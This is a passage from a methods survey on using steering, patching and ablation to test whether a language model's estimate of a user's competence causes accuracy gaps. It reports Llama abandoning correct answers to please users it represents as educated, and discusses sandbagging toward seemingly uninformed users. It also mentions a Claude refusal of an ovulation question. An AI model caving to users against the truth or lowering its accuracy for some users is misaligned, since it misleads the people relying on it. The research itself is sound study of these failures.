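The "educated" setting made Llama accept almost anything the user said, and the "uneducated" setting made it resist both bad objections and good ones. Which setting gives more correct answers therefore depends on how often users are right when they object. Let *q* be the share of disputes in which the user is right, and assume that every correct answer the model doesn't give up stays correct. (It could also switch to some third number.) The share of correct final answers is then

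- 0.64*q* + 0.61(1 − *q*) when steered toward "uneducated"
- 0.995*q* + 0.03(1 − *q*) when steered toward "educated"
- 0.86*q* + 0.38(1 − *q*) with no steering.

The "uneducated" setting gives more correct answers than the "educated" setting when users are right in less than about 62 percent of disputes. This threshold comes from solving 0.58 = 0.935*q*, where *q* is the share of disputes in which the user is right. The "uneducated" setting gives more correct answers than the unsteered model only when that share is below about 51 percent. If users are right in one dispute out of five, Llama is correct 62 percent of the time in the "uneducated" setting, 48 percent with no steering and 22 percent in the "educated" setting. If they are right in four out of five, the figures are 63, 76 and 80 percent.

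This is good evidence that the direction affects whether final answers are correct, since a random push of the same size had almost no effect. But it doesn't support the simple idea that a low estimate makes answers worse. It also doesn't fit the original account of sandbagging, in which a model gives users who seem uninformed the answers they already believe, because Llama did this far more for users it represented as educated. The direction may mainly change how much the model defers to users, which is different from its estimate of their competence.

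The experiment also can't explain the accuracy gap, because it starts after the first answers, which the author supplied. Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted errors in the model's first answers, with no dispute from the user. To test the gap, one would steer Llama before it answers the duck problem and count how often it answers 18.

Llama's replies were shortest in the "educated" setting, where it gave in most often, so it probably wasn't redoing the arithmetic. Newer models may behave differently. One commenter on the post tried the exchange once on Claude Opus 5, which recalculated the sum and kept the answer of 18. But it also recognized the problem as a well-known test item, which makes the trial less informative.

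The length allowed for a reply also affects how well a model rechecks its answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked Qwen3-4B multiple-choice questions and then replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With replies limited to 96 tokens, the model corrected 12.3 percent of its wrong answers, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2 percent, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Steering experiments that cut replies short may therefore measure how readily a model changes its answer, but not what it does when it can work through the problem.

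Lee also tried to steer the model into keeping its right answers. The best setting cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1 percent to zero, but it also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8 to 1.5 percent, so accuracy didn't change. Lee gave the model no room to reason in this test. Like the Llama experiment, it shows why a study of steering should count both kinds of change, since counting only abandoned answers would have made the steering look successful.

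### Experiments that steer the estimate but don't count errors

An experiment on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, tested programming skill instead of schooling. ChatGPT wrote 400 prompts about Python problems, half in the style of experts and half in the style of novices, and none mentioned experience. A probe at layer 16 correctly classified 88.3 percent of the test prompts as expert or novice.

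The author then told the chat version of the model to treat the user as a beginner, and asked for help with one of two ways to speed up matrix multiplication, a simple one and a complex one. Steering toward "expert" changed how much the model wrote, and one steered reply mentioned Strassen's algorithm, a faster method that the unsteered reply left out. But at every steering strength from 10 to 310, the model explained the simple method, and at 310 it still described that method as easier for beginners.

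The author had several doubts about the probe. It classified a string of punctuation marks as the work of an expert with complete confidence, and it did badly on multi-turn conversations. The training prompts came from a single chatbot, so the probe may have learned that chatbot's habits. The author also trained it on the base version of Gemma but used it to steer the chat version. The unchanged recommendation might therefore mean only that the probe steers poorly. Another possible explanation is that the instruction to treat the user as a beginner stayed in the prompt, where every later layer could still use it.

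In 2025, Chen, Wu and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to these user representations in several open chatbots (*What Kind of User Are You?*). They measured two links of the causal diagram separately. For the link from cue to estimate, they trained probes on role-played conversations like those in the dashboard study, then removed single words from the user's messages and recorded how much the probe's prediction changed.

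To test whether the estimate affects the output, Chen and colleagues steered the models while the models answered 120 requests. They report that steering had the same effects on the answers as stating the user's attributes in the prompt. When they gradually raised the estimate of the user's wealth, the prices of the suggested items also rose gradually. This is better evidence than a price rise after a single large increase in the estimate, because random damage to the model would be unlikely to raise prices in small steps.

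The analysis doesn't yet test accuracy, because it measures the style and content of answers to requests that have no single right answer. Its two links also aren't enough to measure an indirect effect, which would require setting the estimate to the value that a real low-cue prompt produces. The researchers instead chose how far to steer. Steering and stating an attribute have similar effects, but the statement might still affect the answer through something other than the estimate.

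Fuentes and Mueller steered along an expertise direction, which changed hiring recommendations and made answers harder or easier to read, as scored by two formulas based on sentence length and vocabulary. They also didn't check whether the answers to their 2,000 career questions were correct.

### Damage from steering itself

Steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction will make it worse at everything. If steering toward "uneducated" lowers accuracy by 5 points, some or all of that drop may be this general damage.

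Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured how steering affects accuracy using Auto Steer, a commercial tool from Goodfire. The tool takes a description of a behaviour, finds components of the activations that go with it, and sets them to new values. The researchers tried 14 behaviours, such as being funny or being concise, on 171 questions from MMLU. Llama-8B scored 66.2 percent when they asked for the behaviour in the prompt and 46.3 percent when they steered, a loss of 19.9 points. Llama-70B fell from 86.9 to 73.4 percent, a loss of 13.5 points. Compared with the same models given neither the request nor the steering, the steered models lost 17.8 and 12.1 points.

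Steering toward the behaviour closest to this topic reduced accuracy the most in the smaller model. Steering Llama-8B to be "educational and accessible" cut its accuracy from 66.1 to 24.7 percent, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. A model that represents its user as a novice might well shift toward accessible explanations, so a researcher who steered a competence direction and saw this drop could easily blame the estimate. But requesting such behaviours in the prompt did not reduce accuracy on average, and Sprejer and colleagues conclude that the steering method caused the loss.

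Some of the lost points came from formatting rather than factual mistakes, because the scoring counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't put it in the required format. This happened mostly in incoherent replies. Sprejer and colleagues used only the tool's recommended steering strength, so weaker steering might have lowered the score much less.

Steering doesn't always do this much harm. Ding and colleagues found that steering with a difference of averages often left the general abilities of Llama models almost intact, while directions from two other methods caused larger and more consistent losses. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) steered models to continue text in that dialect and found changes of −1.5 to +2.5 points on MMLU and a set of grade-school math problems, all within sampling error. Researchers therefore have to measure general damage for each direction,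 layer and strength.

### Control directions

The usual control is a push of the same length in a random direction. In a model with 5,120 activations per token, a random direction typically has only about 1.4 percent of its length along the education direction. A researcher can remove even that overlap by replacing the random direction *r* with *r* − (*r*·*v*)*v*, which has no component along the education direction *v*.

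Cho and colleagues used both controls in a study of truthfulness that is a useful model for studying accuracy. They trained a probe to separate correct from incorrect answers and steered along the probe's direction. Steering changed the rate of false answers by 9.1 points in Qwen2-7B, while random and orthogonal pushes changed it by less than one point.

Control directions can change answers too. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), steering along orthogonal directions reversed a fair number of yes-or-no answers. As the steering got stronger, the share of reversed answers levelled off around half, as one would expect if the model were guessing. The learned direction reversed more. In Lee's tests on Qwen3-8B, random directions changed how often the model abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones, and the learned direction had only a weak effect. The education direction's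 effect therefore counts only to the extent that it exceeds the effect of the controls.

A single random direction, as in the Llama experiment, gives only one point of comparison. *Represented but misread* compares each learned direction with 100 controls and reports its rank among them. The probability that a learned direction would have a larger effect than all 100 by chance is about 1 percent.

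A fair control must also be the right size. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a push of a given length can be trivial along one direction and extreme along another. Researchers can match controls by length or by scale, meaning the size of the push relative to the normal variation along its direction. This choice can determine whether a result passes the usual 5 percent threshold. For Gemma 3 4B, the learned direction in *Represented but misread* ranked in the top 4 percent of controls matched by length, but only in the top 6 percent of those matched by scale.

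*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* matches controls by their effect instead. The researchers run the model on neutral sentences with and without each push and measure the average change in its next-token predictions. They then adjust the strengths until every direction changes those predictions equally. Two directions matched this way could still differ in how much they change the model's predictions on a biology question. This method is therefore inconclusive too, and using two kinds of matching is safer than relying on one.

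A *positive control* guards against the opposite mistake, missing a real effect. If steering toward "uneducated" doesn't change accuracy, the steering may have been too weak or applied in the wrong place. Running the same procedure with a direction known to change answers, such as Cho and colleagues' truthfulness direction, would show whether the procedure can detect an effect.

### Accuracy at every strength

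A *dose-response curve* shows the outcome at many steering strengths in both directions. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, drew such curves for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The intended behaviour became stronger at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded because the text was becoming incoherent. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as the strength increased. A test at one high strength would have shown mostly this loss of quality.

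For a competence direction, the way accuracy changes with steering strength helps distinguish an effect of the estimate from general damage caused by steering. In this invented example, accuracy is the percentage of correct answers, and strength is in standard deviations toward "educated".

| | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the estimate matters | 74 | 77 | 80 | 82 | 83 |
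| Only general damage | 72 | 78 | 80 | 78 | 72 |
| Both | 66 | 75 | 80 | 80 | 75 |

General damage from steering lowers accuracy whether the estimate is pushed up or down, while a real effect of the estimate raises it on one side and lowers it on the other. Half the difference in accuracy between the two sides therefore gives the effect of the estimate, but only if the damage is equally large on both. At a strength of 2, this is (80 − 75)/2 = 2.5 points, the same as (82 − 77)/2 in the first row. The control directions can help check whether the damage is equal.

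Steering toward a higher estimate may not reduce errors even if the estimate does affect answers. Steering can't add knowledge the model lacks, and a model that already treats an anonymous questioner as fairly educated has little to gain from a higher estimate. Steering toward a lower estimate is then more informative, but damage from steering is also easiest to mistake for an effect of the estimate in that direction.

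Such curves require many questions. For a model that scores 80 percent on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, the margin of error is about 2.7 points, as large as Claude's accuracy gap between the two matched American biographies. Asking the same questions with and without steering narrows the margin, because questions that the model gets right or wrong both times no longer add noise to the comparison. The check for general damage needs the same precision. The dialect study's margins were about 3.5 points on MMLU and 3.8 on the math problems, so it could have missed damage as large as the gap between the biographies.

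## Patching and ablating the estimate to see whether the gap closes

Steering a model along a direction can change its answers even if that direction doesn't explain its answers to ordinary prompts. When Fuentes and Mueller steered Llama-3-8B one way along an expertise direction, the share of candidates it recommended hiring rose from 95.3 to 98.9 percent. When they steered it the other way, the share fell to 41.2 percent. Without steering, though, the candidates it rejected often scored higher on that direction than the ones it accepted.

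Patching avoids this problem by giving the model an estimate that a real prompt produced. Ablation removes the difference between the two estimates. If the estimate causes the gap, both methods should shrink it. No study published by December 2026 appears to have patched or ablated a model's estimate of its user's competence and then scored whether the answers were correct. The procedure below therefore combines steps from studies of other properties.

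### Swapping one component between two prompts

Llama 3-8B suits the test because researchers can access its activations and its gap is large enough to explain. On SciQ it scored about 14 points lower for the less educated users in the set based on real doctoral students' biographies. The high-cue prompt contains one of those students' biographies, and the low-cue prompt asks the same question after a less educated user's biography. The competence direction, *v*, has length one and points toward "educated".

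1. Run the model on both prompts for every question and score the answers. Record the activations *h*(high) and *h*(low) at the tokens the prompts share, which are the question, the answer options and the few tokens that close the user's message.
2. At each of those tokens, compute the component along the competence direction, *p*(high) = *h*(high)·*v* and *p*(low) = *h*(low)·*v*.
3. Run the low-cue prompt again and replace only that component. The activations become *h*′ = *h*(low) + (*p*(high) − *p*(low))*v*.
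4. Score the new answers, and count refusals and badly formatted answers separately from wrong ones.
5. Repeat in reverse. Run the high-cue prompt with *h*′ = *h*(high) + (*p*(low) − *p*(high))*v* and count how many correct answers the model loses.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with control directions, and once with each prompt's own activations in place of the other's. The last of these should change nothing, so any change reveals a bug in the code.

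The formula in step 3 comes from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023). If the component along *v* is 5 on the high-cue prompt and −1 on the low-cue prompt, the patch adds 6*v* to the low-cue activation. It leaves everything perpendicular to *v* unchanged, including most traces of the low-cue prompt's spelling and subject.

Patching several layers requires a small change to the formula, because the first patch alters what the later layers compute. At each layer, *h*′ = *h* + (*p*(high) − *h*·*v*)*v* sets the component to its high-cue value regardless of what the model has just computed. Answers that begin with written reasoning need another change, because the model can draw on the biography again at every word it writes, and those words have no counterpart in the other run. One option is to hold the component at its average high-cue value while the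 model writes.

The simplest score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

(patched accuracy − low-cue accuracy) / (high-cue accuracy − low-cue accuracy)

In the earlier invented example, patching the high estimate into the low-cue prompt closed 3 of the 8 points, and the reverse patch lost 2 points. A study should report both figures in points as well as shares of the gap, because when the gap is only two points, a one-point difference due to chance looks like half the effect.

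*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) uses the same ratio with a finer measure, the model's score for one answer minus its score for another. This can reveal a shift too small to change any answers. The competence test could similarly use the correct option's score minus that of the highest-scoring wrong option, although the accuracy gap is still what needs explaining.

The researcher also needs to track individual questions, because a patch that corrects 40 answers and spoils 40 others leaves accuracy unchanged, just as a patch that does nothing would. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues, 2026) compared translated problems with versions that used local names, places and currencies. The largest models showed no significant difference in accuracy, but they missed different questions in the two versions.

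Patching only the questions that the model got wrong for the less educated user inflates the result. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports patches on 42 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly. Patching in an average direction corrected 8 of them, or 19 percent. That figure alone can't show that the direction carries the right information, because any disturbance strong enough to change a wrong yes-or-no answer counts as a correction. Also patching the questions that the model already gets right reveals the problem, because the same disturbance makes some of those answers wrong.

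### Removing the difference instead of swapping it

Ablation doesn't need a matched prompt for every question. *Projection ablation* deletes the component along the direction, as described earlier:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

*Mean ablation* replaces it with a constant:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* + *μv*

Here *μ* is the average of *h*·*v* over a balanced set of high-cue and low-cue prompts. Either operation gives every prompt the same component along *v*, so the remaining gap is a controlled direct effect.

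Projection ablation and mean ablation can give different results because zero isn't a neutral value. In the example above, the component was 5 on the high-cue prompt and −1 on the low-cue prompt. Projection ablation sets both to 0, which moves the high-cue prompt five-sixths of the way to the low-cue value but the low-cue prompt only one-sixth of the way to the high-cue value. If the estimate matters, the gap will close mostly because the educated user's answers get worse. Mean ablation sets both to 2, halfway between. A study needs to report accuracy for each group of users before and after ablation, because reporting only that the gap closed would hide this difference.

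Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such interventions on one scale. If *m* is the midpoint of a component's values on two paired prompts and Δ is the partner's value minus the prompt's own, then replacing the component with a value *c* is a dose of

λ = 2(*m* − *c*)/Δ

A dose of +1 keeps the prompt's own value, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 sets it to the partner's value. In the example, projection ablation gives a dose of −0.67 for the high-cue prompt and +0.67 for the low-cue prompt. Calculating the dose for each prompt shows whether an ablation treated both groups equally.

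Some studies subtract more than the whole component. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* multiplies the subtracted component by a strength α, so *h*′ = *h* − α(*h*·*v*)*v*, and raises α to 5. Setting α = 1 removes the component, while α = 5 reverses it and makes it four times as large. If an accuracy gap closed only at such strengths, the result would be closer to steering than to ablation.

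### Which layer, and which words

Patches at the shared tokens have to avoid both ends of the network. Before the first layer, nothing from the biography has reached the word "oxygen", so its activations are the same after either biography and patching them does nothing. After the last layer, the activations at the last token already determine the next word, so copying all of them copies the answer. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* leaves out the final layer for this reason.

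Copying all the activations at the question's tokens from one prompt to the other transfers the effects of the user's wording along with the model's estimate of the user. The question is the same in both prompts, but by a middle layer the activations at its tokens also contain information from the text before them. If that text is a biography about fishing in broken English, the activations at a word in the question, such as "oxygen", may reflect the fishing, the grammar and the informal tone as well as a low estimate of the user. The patch replaces all of this, so if accuracy recovers, the result is consistent with either the estimate or the wording having caused the worse answers.

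Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if two prompts have the same length and their tokens line up, copying every activation at one layer from one run to the other always closes 100 percent of the gap between their outputs. Patching only some tokens may close less of the gap, because the rest of the network can still use the original biography.

The same problem affects patches on the cue itself. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), the paired prompts differ at two tokens, and the researchers note that patching those tokens in an early layer comes close to replacing the words. In the competence test, copying the activations at "doctorate" onto "no training" in layer 2 would amount to rewriting the biography.

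The study replaces one of the patched activations with the activation from a different item, to check whether it has to come from the same item. The competence test could do the same by taking the educated user's component from a question about volcanoes and inserting it while the model answers one about blood cells. If the component carries an estimate of the user, it should help about as much from either question. If only the component from the matching question helps, it probably carries something about the answer.

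Researchers should use separate data to choose the layer, as they should for the steering strength. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) scanned eight layers on 128 questions from one benchmark and fixed one layer for each position to be patched. It then ran the experiment on 512 questions from another benchmark, patching in both directions. For the competence test, researchers could choose the layer where the patch most reliably changes the model's revealed belief about the user's schooling, measured on separate conversations, instead of choosing by accuracy.

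Patching the same token at an early layer and patching every token at the chosen layer help show that the chosen site is specific. In *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of how audio models use tone of voice, patching the answer token at layer 1 had almost no effect, while patching it at layer 26 of one model shifted the output as expected. Patching every token at the later layer also moved the output, but the forward and reverse patches no longer had consistently opposite effects. A competence patch would have the same fault if it improved the less educated user's answers and the reverse patch also improved the educated user's answers.

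### Erasing more than one direction

A single direction may not hold the whole estimate, and the direction defined by a probe's weights is an especially poor one to delete. Suppose the average activations of educated and less educated users differ by 3 on one axis and by 4 on another. The second axis also varies a lot for unrelated reasons, so the probe relies almost entirely on the first. Deleting the probe's direction removes the difference of 3 but leaves the difference of 4, so a new probe could still tell the groups apart.

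*Iterative nullspace projection*, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, repeats the deletion. The researcher trains a linear probe, deletes its direction, trains a new one on what is left, and continues until new probes trained the same way on that data do no better than guessing. Each round removes another dimension along with anything else it encoded, and the method doesn't limit this damage.

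*LEACE*, from Belrose and colleagues (2023), reaches a stronger result in one step. It makes the average activations of the groups identical, and this guarantees that no linear classifier can beat one that ignores the activations. For two groups the formula is

*h*′ = *h* − [*w*·(*h* − *μ*) / *w*·Δ*μ*] Δ*μ*

where *w* is the ideal linear probe's weights, *μ* is now the overall average of the activations, and Δ*μ* is the difference between the two groups' averages. The method uses the probe to measure how far an activation leans toward one group, then subtracts that amount along the difference of averages. Among all linear edits that make the averages equal, this one changes the activations least. Deleting the difference-of-averages direction by ordinary projection also makes the two averages equal, but it usually changes the activations more.

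The averages for three education levels can differ along two independent directions, so complete erasure may require removing two dimensions. Removing only the "college versus some schooling" direction would leave whatever separates the high school average from the line between the other two.

Both guarantees cover only linear classifiers, and a language model's layers are not linear, so the model might still recover the user's education from what remains. They also hold only for data similar to what the erasure was fitted on, so a method fitted to role-played conversations may leave the estimate intact for real users. Finally, they apply only at the layers and tokens where the researcher erased the property. Later layers can recompute it from the biography unless the erasure continues there.

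In 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed *amnesic probing*, in which they erased a property such as a word's part of speech and measured how much the model's word predictions suffered, compared with deleting the same number of random directions. How easily a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it. To apply this method to competence, one would erase the education subspace for all users and compare the accuracy gap before and after. A smaller gap would show that the model was using something in that subspace. An unchanged gap would be weaker evidence that it was not, because of the limits above.

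Recent work suggests that information about users spreads over several dimensions. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* divides user personas into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, each with subcategories, and finds that personas occupy coherent low-dimensional subspaces rather than one general "user" direction. Moving the activations within these subspaces changed the profile that the model inferred. The paper studied refusal, so its results are more relevant to the structure of the estimate and to declined answers, like Claude's refusal of the ovulation question, than to mistakes.

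Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, built a subspace of this kind for 13 user attributes, including education. They asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user in each conversation. Then they trained two small matrices to make a second copy of the model, which saw only the question, give the same answers as the original. The first matrix compressed the original's activations after the conversation into 128 numbers, and the second wrote those numbers into the copy. The 128 numbers had to carry the model's beliefs about the user because they were the copy's only information about the conversation.

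Writing to this subspace changed those beliefs much more effectively than steering the full activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, it changed the model's answer about the target attribute 78 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for steering the full activations and 13 percent for a random push of the same size. Answers about the other attributes also changed 37 percent of the time, so editing the model's belief about a user's education would often change its other beliefs about that user.

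The general formula for patching a subspace is

*h*′ = *h*(low) + *PP*ᵀ(*h*(high) − *h*(low))

where the columns of *P* are perpendicular directions of length one. With one column, this is the patch in step 3. With as many columns as the model has activations per token, it copies everything. Each added dimension therefore makes it less likely that the patch misses part of the estimate and more likely that it carries over the wording.

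### Ablating the features behind education stereotypes

The method a researcher uses to choose what to ablate can reverse the result. Shan and Mueller (2025) studied this in Gemma-2-9B in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it.

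They gave the model lists of eight occupations, drawn from a set of 41, and asked it to assign each a level of education, from high school to doctorate. They then compared the model's answers with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The education here belongs to the occupation and has nothing to do with the user. Their measure of bias was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ *P*(*c*) log [*P*(*c*)/*R*(*c*)]

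where *P*(*c*) is the share of the model's answers that named level *c* and *R*(*c*) is the real share. It is zero when the two match.

They chose features in two ways. Attribution ranks features by how much setting each one to zero is estimated to change the probability of the model's answer. Correlation ranks them by how closely their activity follows the education label. For each method, they took the top 100 features per layer, set them to zero at the last token of each item, and asked for the education levels again.

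| Features set to zero | Divergence from real figures | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.692 | |
| Chosen by attribution | 2.969 | +75.5% |
| Chosen by correlation | 1.172 | −30.7% |
| On both lists | 1.600 | −5.4% |
| On the attribution list only | 2.872 | +69.7% |

Removing the features with the largest estimated effect on the answers made the bias much worse, because the model then almost always answered "bachelor's degree". For teachers, its answers went from 75 percent bachelor's and 25 percent master's to 100 percent bachelor's. For counselors, they went from mostly master's degrees to 86 percent bachelor's and 14 percent high school. Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse", and it suggests that the removed features had helped the model distinguish between occupations.

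Correlation did better on this measure, but the measure favors spread-out answers. Before the ablation, the model always assigned lawyers a doctorate. Afterwards, 29 percent of its answers for lawyers were a bachelor's degree. The measure compares the answers with a distribution, so a lower figure means less stereotyping, not more correct answers.

The attribution ablations also did more general damage. They raised the output's *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, by about 30 percent on average across tasks, compared with 4 percent for the correlation ablations. Asking for the education level before the occupation changed which ablations helped, and in the smaller Gemma-2-2B every method slightly increased education bias.

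Shan and Mueller also say that the attributed features detect formal, technical and academic language, and that the model uses this language as a stand-in for competence. If they are right, ablating an estimate of competence could also remove the model's sensitivity to formal wording, which the test has to keep separate from the estimate. But their evidence is thin, because the five features they describe in detail came from the tasks that link names to race and gender, and respond to things like dates, numbers and programming syntax.

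One of their checks does score correct answers. They ablated features linked to gender and occupation, then had the model work out whom a pronoun referred to in 720 sentences. Accuracy rose from 78.5 percent to between 81.1 and 81.4 percent, and on the 240 sentences that contradict a gender stereotype it rose from 69.6 to between 78.3 and 79.6 percent. All four ways of choosing features gave almost the same gain, so the result is weak evidence about which features mattered. But it shows that ablating a stereotype can improve accuracy, which is the kind of effect the competence test looks for.

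The collapse into "bachelor's degree" suggests that choosing features by their effect on the answer is risky for that test. Features that strongly affect whether Llama answers a biology question correctly probably include the ones that represent the biology. Ablating them would lower accuracy for everyone and might shrink the gap by pushing both groups' answers toward guessing. It is safer to choose features that vary with the competence cue and then measure their effect on the answers.

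### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

A patch along a single direction can change the answer in the expected way without changing anything the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen. As a simple example, suppose a model has a *disconnected* number that is 1 for educated users and −1 for less educated ones, but no later part of the model uses it. The model also has a *dormant* number that is 0 for everyone, but raising it would make the answers more accurate.

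Now suppose we patch along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The component along *v* is 1/√2 for the educated user and −1/√2 for the less educated one, so the patch adds √2*v* = (1, 1) to the less educated user's activations, changing them from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value that no ordinary prompt produces, and accuracy improves. The improvement wrongly suggests that education affects this model's answers.

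Makelov and colleagues found real cases in which researchers had trained a direction to have the largest effect on the output. In one, a direction in a middle layer of a small model seemed to store the position of a name in a sentence, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that such misleading directions are probably common inside MLP layers, the parts of the model that process each token separately, and less of a problem in the residual stream. They don't reject the method entirely, because they also found a direction for the same property that passed further checks.

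In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that it can also cover explanations most people would find intuitive and desirable, so applying it strictly would mean discarding good results. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

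The disagreement is about how to interpret cases where patching part of an activation has a larger effect than patching all of it. In the two-number example, copying both numbers gives (1, 0), and accuracy doesn't change. The patched direction may have created an effect, or there may be a real effect at that site, which something else there normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues consider the second interpretation possible but implausible as a general rule.

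Tanyel and Ayvaz explain where much of the excess comes from. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of copying the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way, and this can happen even if the part hasn't isolated the concept more cleanly. A training method that rewards larger effects will find such parts wherever they exist. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained in the usual way to reverse the model's judgment of a film review moved the model's answer three times as far as replacing the entire review. When they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole, most of the excess disappeared.

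At every site where a researcher patches the competence direction, they should also patch the whole activation as a reference. If patching the whole activation closes 2 points of the gap and patching the direction alone closes 3, the rest of the activation must be lowering accuracy by roughly a point (accuracy doesn't add up as neatly as the scores in the proof). That could be because the educated biography also distracts the model, or because the patch has opened a dormant pathway. Patching between the crossed prompts described earlier, which differ only in "a doctorate" and "no training", leaves much less in the rest of the activation to offset the estimate's effect.

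Whether a patch activates a dormant component also depends on the patch's direction. A dormant component has the same value on both kinds of prompt, so it contributes nothing to the difference between their averages, and a patch along that difference can't activate it. A patch along probe weights, or along a direction trained to change the answer, could activate it. Using the difference between averages avoids this problem only if the averages come from the same kind of prompt as the test, because a direction from role-played conversations could contain components that never vary between the test's two biographies.

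### Later layers that compensate

Ablation has a different weakness, which makes effects look too small. Researchers have often found that when they delete one component of a model, later components change what they do and partly restore the original behaviour, an effect called *self-repair*. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the most systematic earlier study concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. If self-repair hides the effect of deleting the competence estimate, the gap could survive even though the estimate normally causes it.

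Ahmad and colleagues argue that some later components always counteract the signal, even in an unmodified model. In their account, deleting the signal removes the input these components respond to, so they stop counteracting it, which looks like compensation even though nothing has been repaired.

To test this, they gave four open models statements to judge true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried 53 to 57 percent of the judgment. They replaced those neurons' activations with values at different doses between the statement's own and its opposite's. At each dose λ, they measured how much a later component contributed to the correct judgment. If a backup switches on only after damage, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. A component that always opposes the signal should respond in proportion, following

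*E*(λ) = *a* + γλ

where *a* is its own contribution, and γ is negative for a component that works against the signal.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The researchers fitted the lines at three doses, and these lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation at two other doses, depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads they could test on another task followed the same rule. The result holds only between the two natural values, beyond which the responses level off. The experiment also concerns single neurons and factual judgments, and an estimate of a user that spreads over many dimensions may behave differently.

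Self-repair may be less of a threat to the competence test than it seems. Suppose a low estimate makes one part of the model give a worse answer, and another part always corrects for half of the harm. The gap that users experience includes this correction, and so does the effect of patching in a natural estimate, so the patch measures the net effect that the test needs. If instead the backup starts only when someone deletes the estimate, ablation puts the model in a state that ordinary prompts never produce, and any gap that remains is weak evidence about the normal model.

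A researcher can check which explanation applies by patching a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the difference between the two estimates. The score difference between the right answer and the strongest wrong one is a better measure than accuracy here, because a steady change in the scores can flip many answers at once. If the score difference changes in a straight line as more is patched, that would fit a fixed opposition, while a sudden bend would suggest a backup or a threshold.

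### The closest experiments

Several studies have carried out part of the test, on the user's apparent competence or on something near it.

| Study | What the researchers changed in the model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fuentes and Mueller | User's expertise, by steering | Reading level, hiring advice |
| *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* | User's education, by steering | Correct answers after the user objects |
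| Holmov and colleagues | User attributes, including education, by writing to a subspace | Model's beliefs about the user, refusals |
| *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization* | Cues to the user's race, gender and age, by ablation | Film recommendations |
| Shan and Mueller | Education level linked to occupations, by ablation | Stereotyping |
| *Causal Tongue-Tie* | Information about cause and effect, by patching | Correct answers |
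| Abo Mokh and colleagues | Names, places and currencies in math problems, by patching | Correct answers |

The film study is the closest in method. It compared matched conversations with and without cues to the user's identity, used patching to find the layers that mattered, and removed the average difference in activations. In Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction at the highest strength cut the share of films associated with the user's race by 12.8 percentage points in conversations that also contained cues to age. Removing a random direction of the same size changed it by 0.1 points. In Mistral 7B, removing the gender direction cut the share of gender-associated films by 16.9 points and changed the share of race-associated films by only 0.4. But across 18 settings, the targeted films became significantly less common in only seven, and in only three of those did the share of films associated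 with the other attribute stay the same.

They also measured accuracy on MMLU, which fell by at most 0.6 points with exact deletion and 2.8 points at the highest strength. This checked for general damage, so it can't show whether deleting the direction would close an accuracy gap between users. The study shares an unsolved problem with the work on biographies. If a conversation mentions Kwanzaa, the model might suggest films about Black characters because it represents the user as Black, or because the subject has come up. The researchers say their design doesn't separate the two.

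Abo Mokh and colleagues come closest to testing the wording explanation. Their 250 grade-school problems exist in Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects, each with a translated version and a version that uses local names, places and currencies. Averaged over 11 models, accuracy was 65.5 percent on the translated problems and 63.4 percent on the localized ones. Patching the words that differ can show where in the model such a change affects the answer, but it doesn't examine the model's estimate of who is asking.

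## Other properties carried by the same direction

Suppose the researcher patches the educated user's component into Llama 3-8B while it answers questions for the less educated user, and its SciQ score rises by 5 points. The researcher chose the direction because it separates users by education. But educated users also tend to write more formally and ask harder questions, so the direction may represent those differences too, and one of them could have raised the score.

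Suppose *u* is a unit vector for another property, such as formality. A patch that adds *cv* to the activations changes the formality component by *c*(*u*·*v*), where *u*·*v* is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the patch adds 6*v* and the cosine is 0.3, the formality component rises by 1.8. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, changing one feature distorts a model's output only slightly when the features are almost at right angles.

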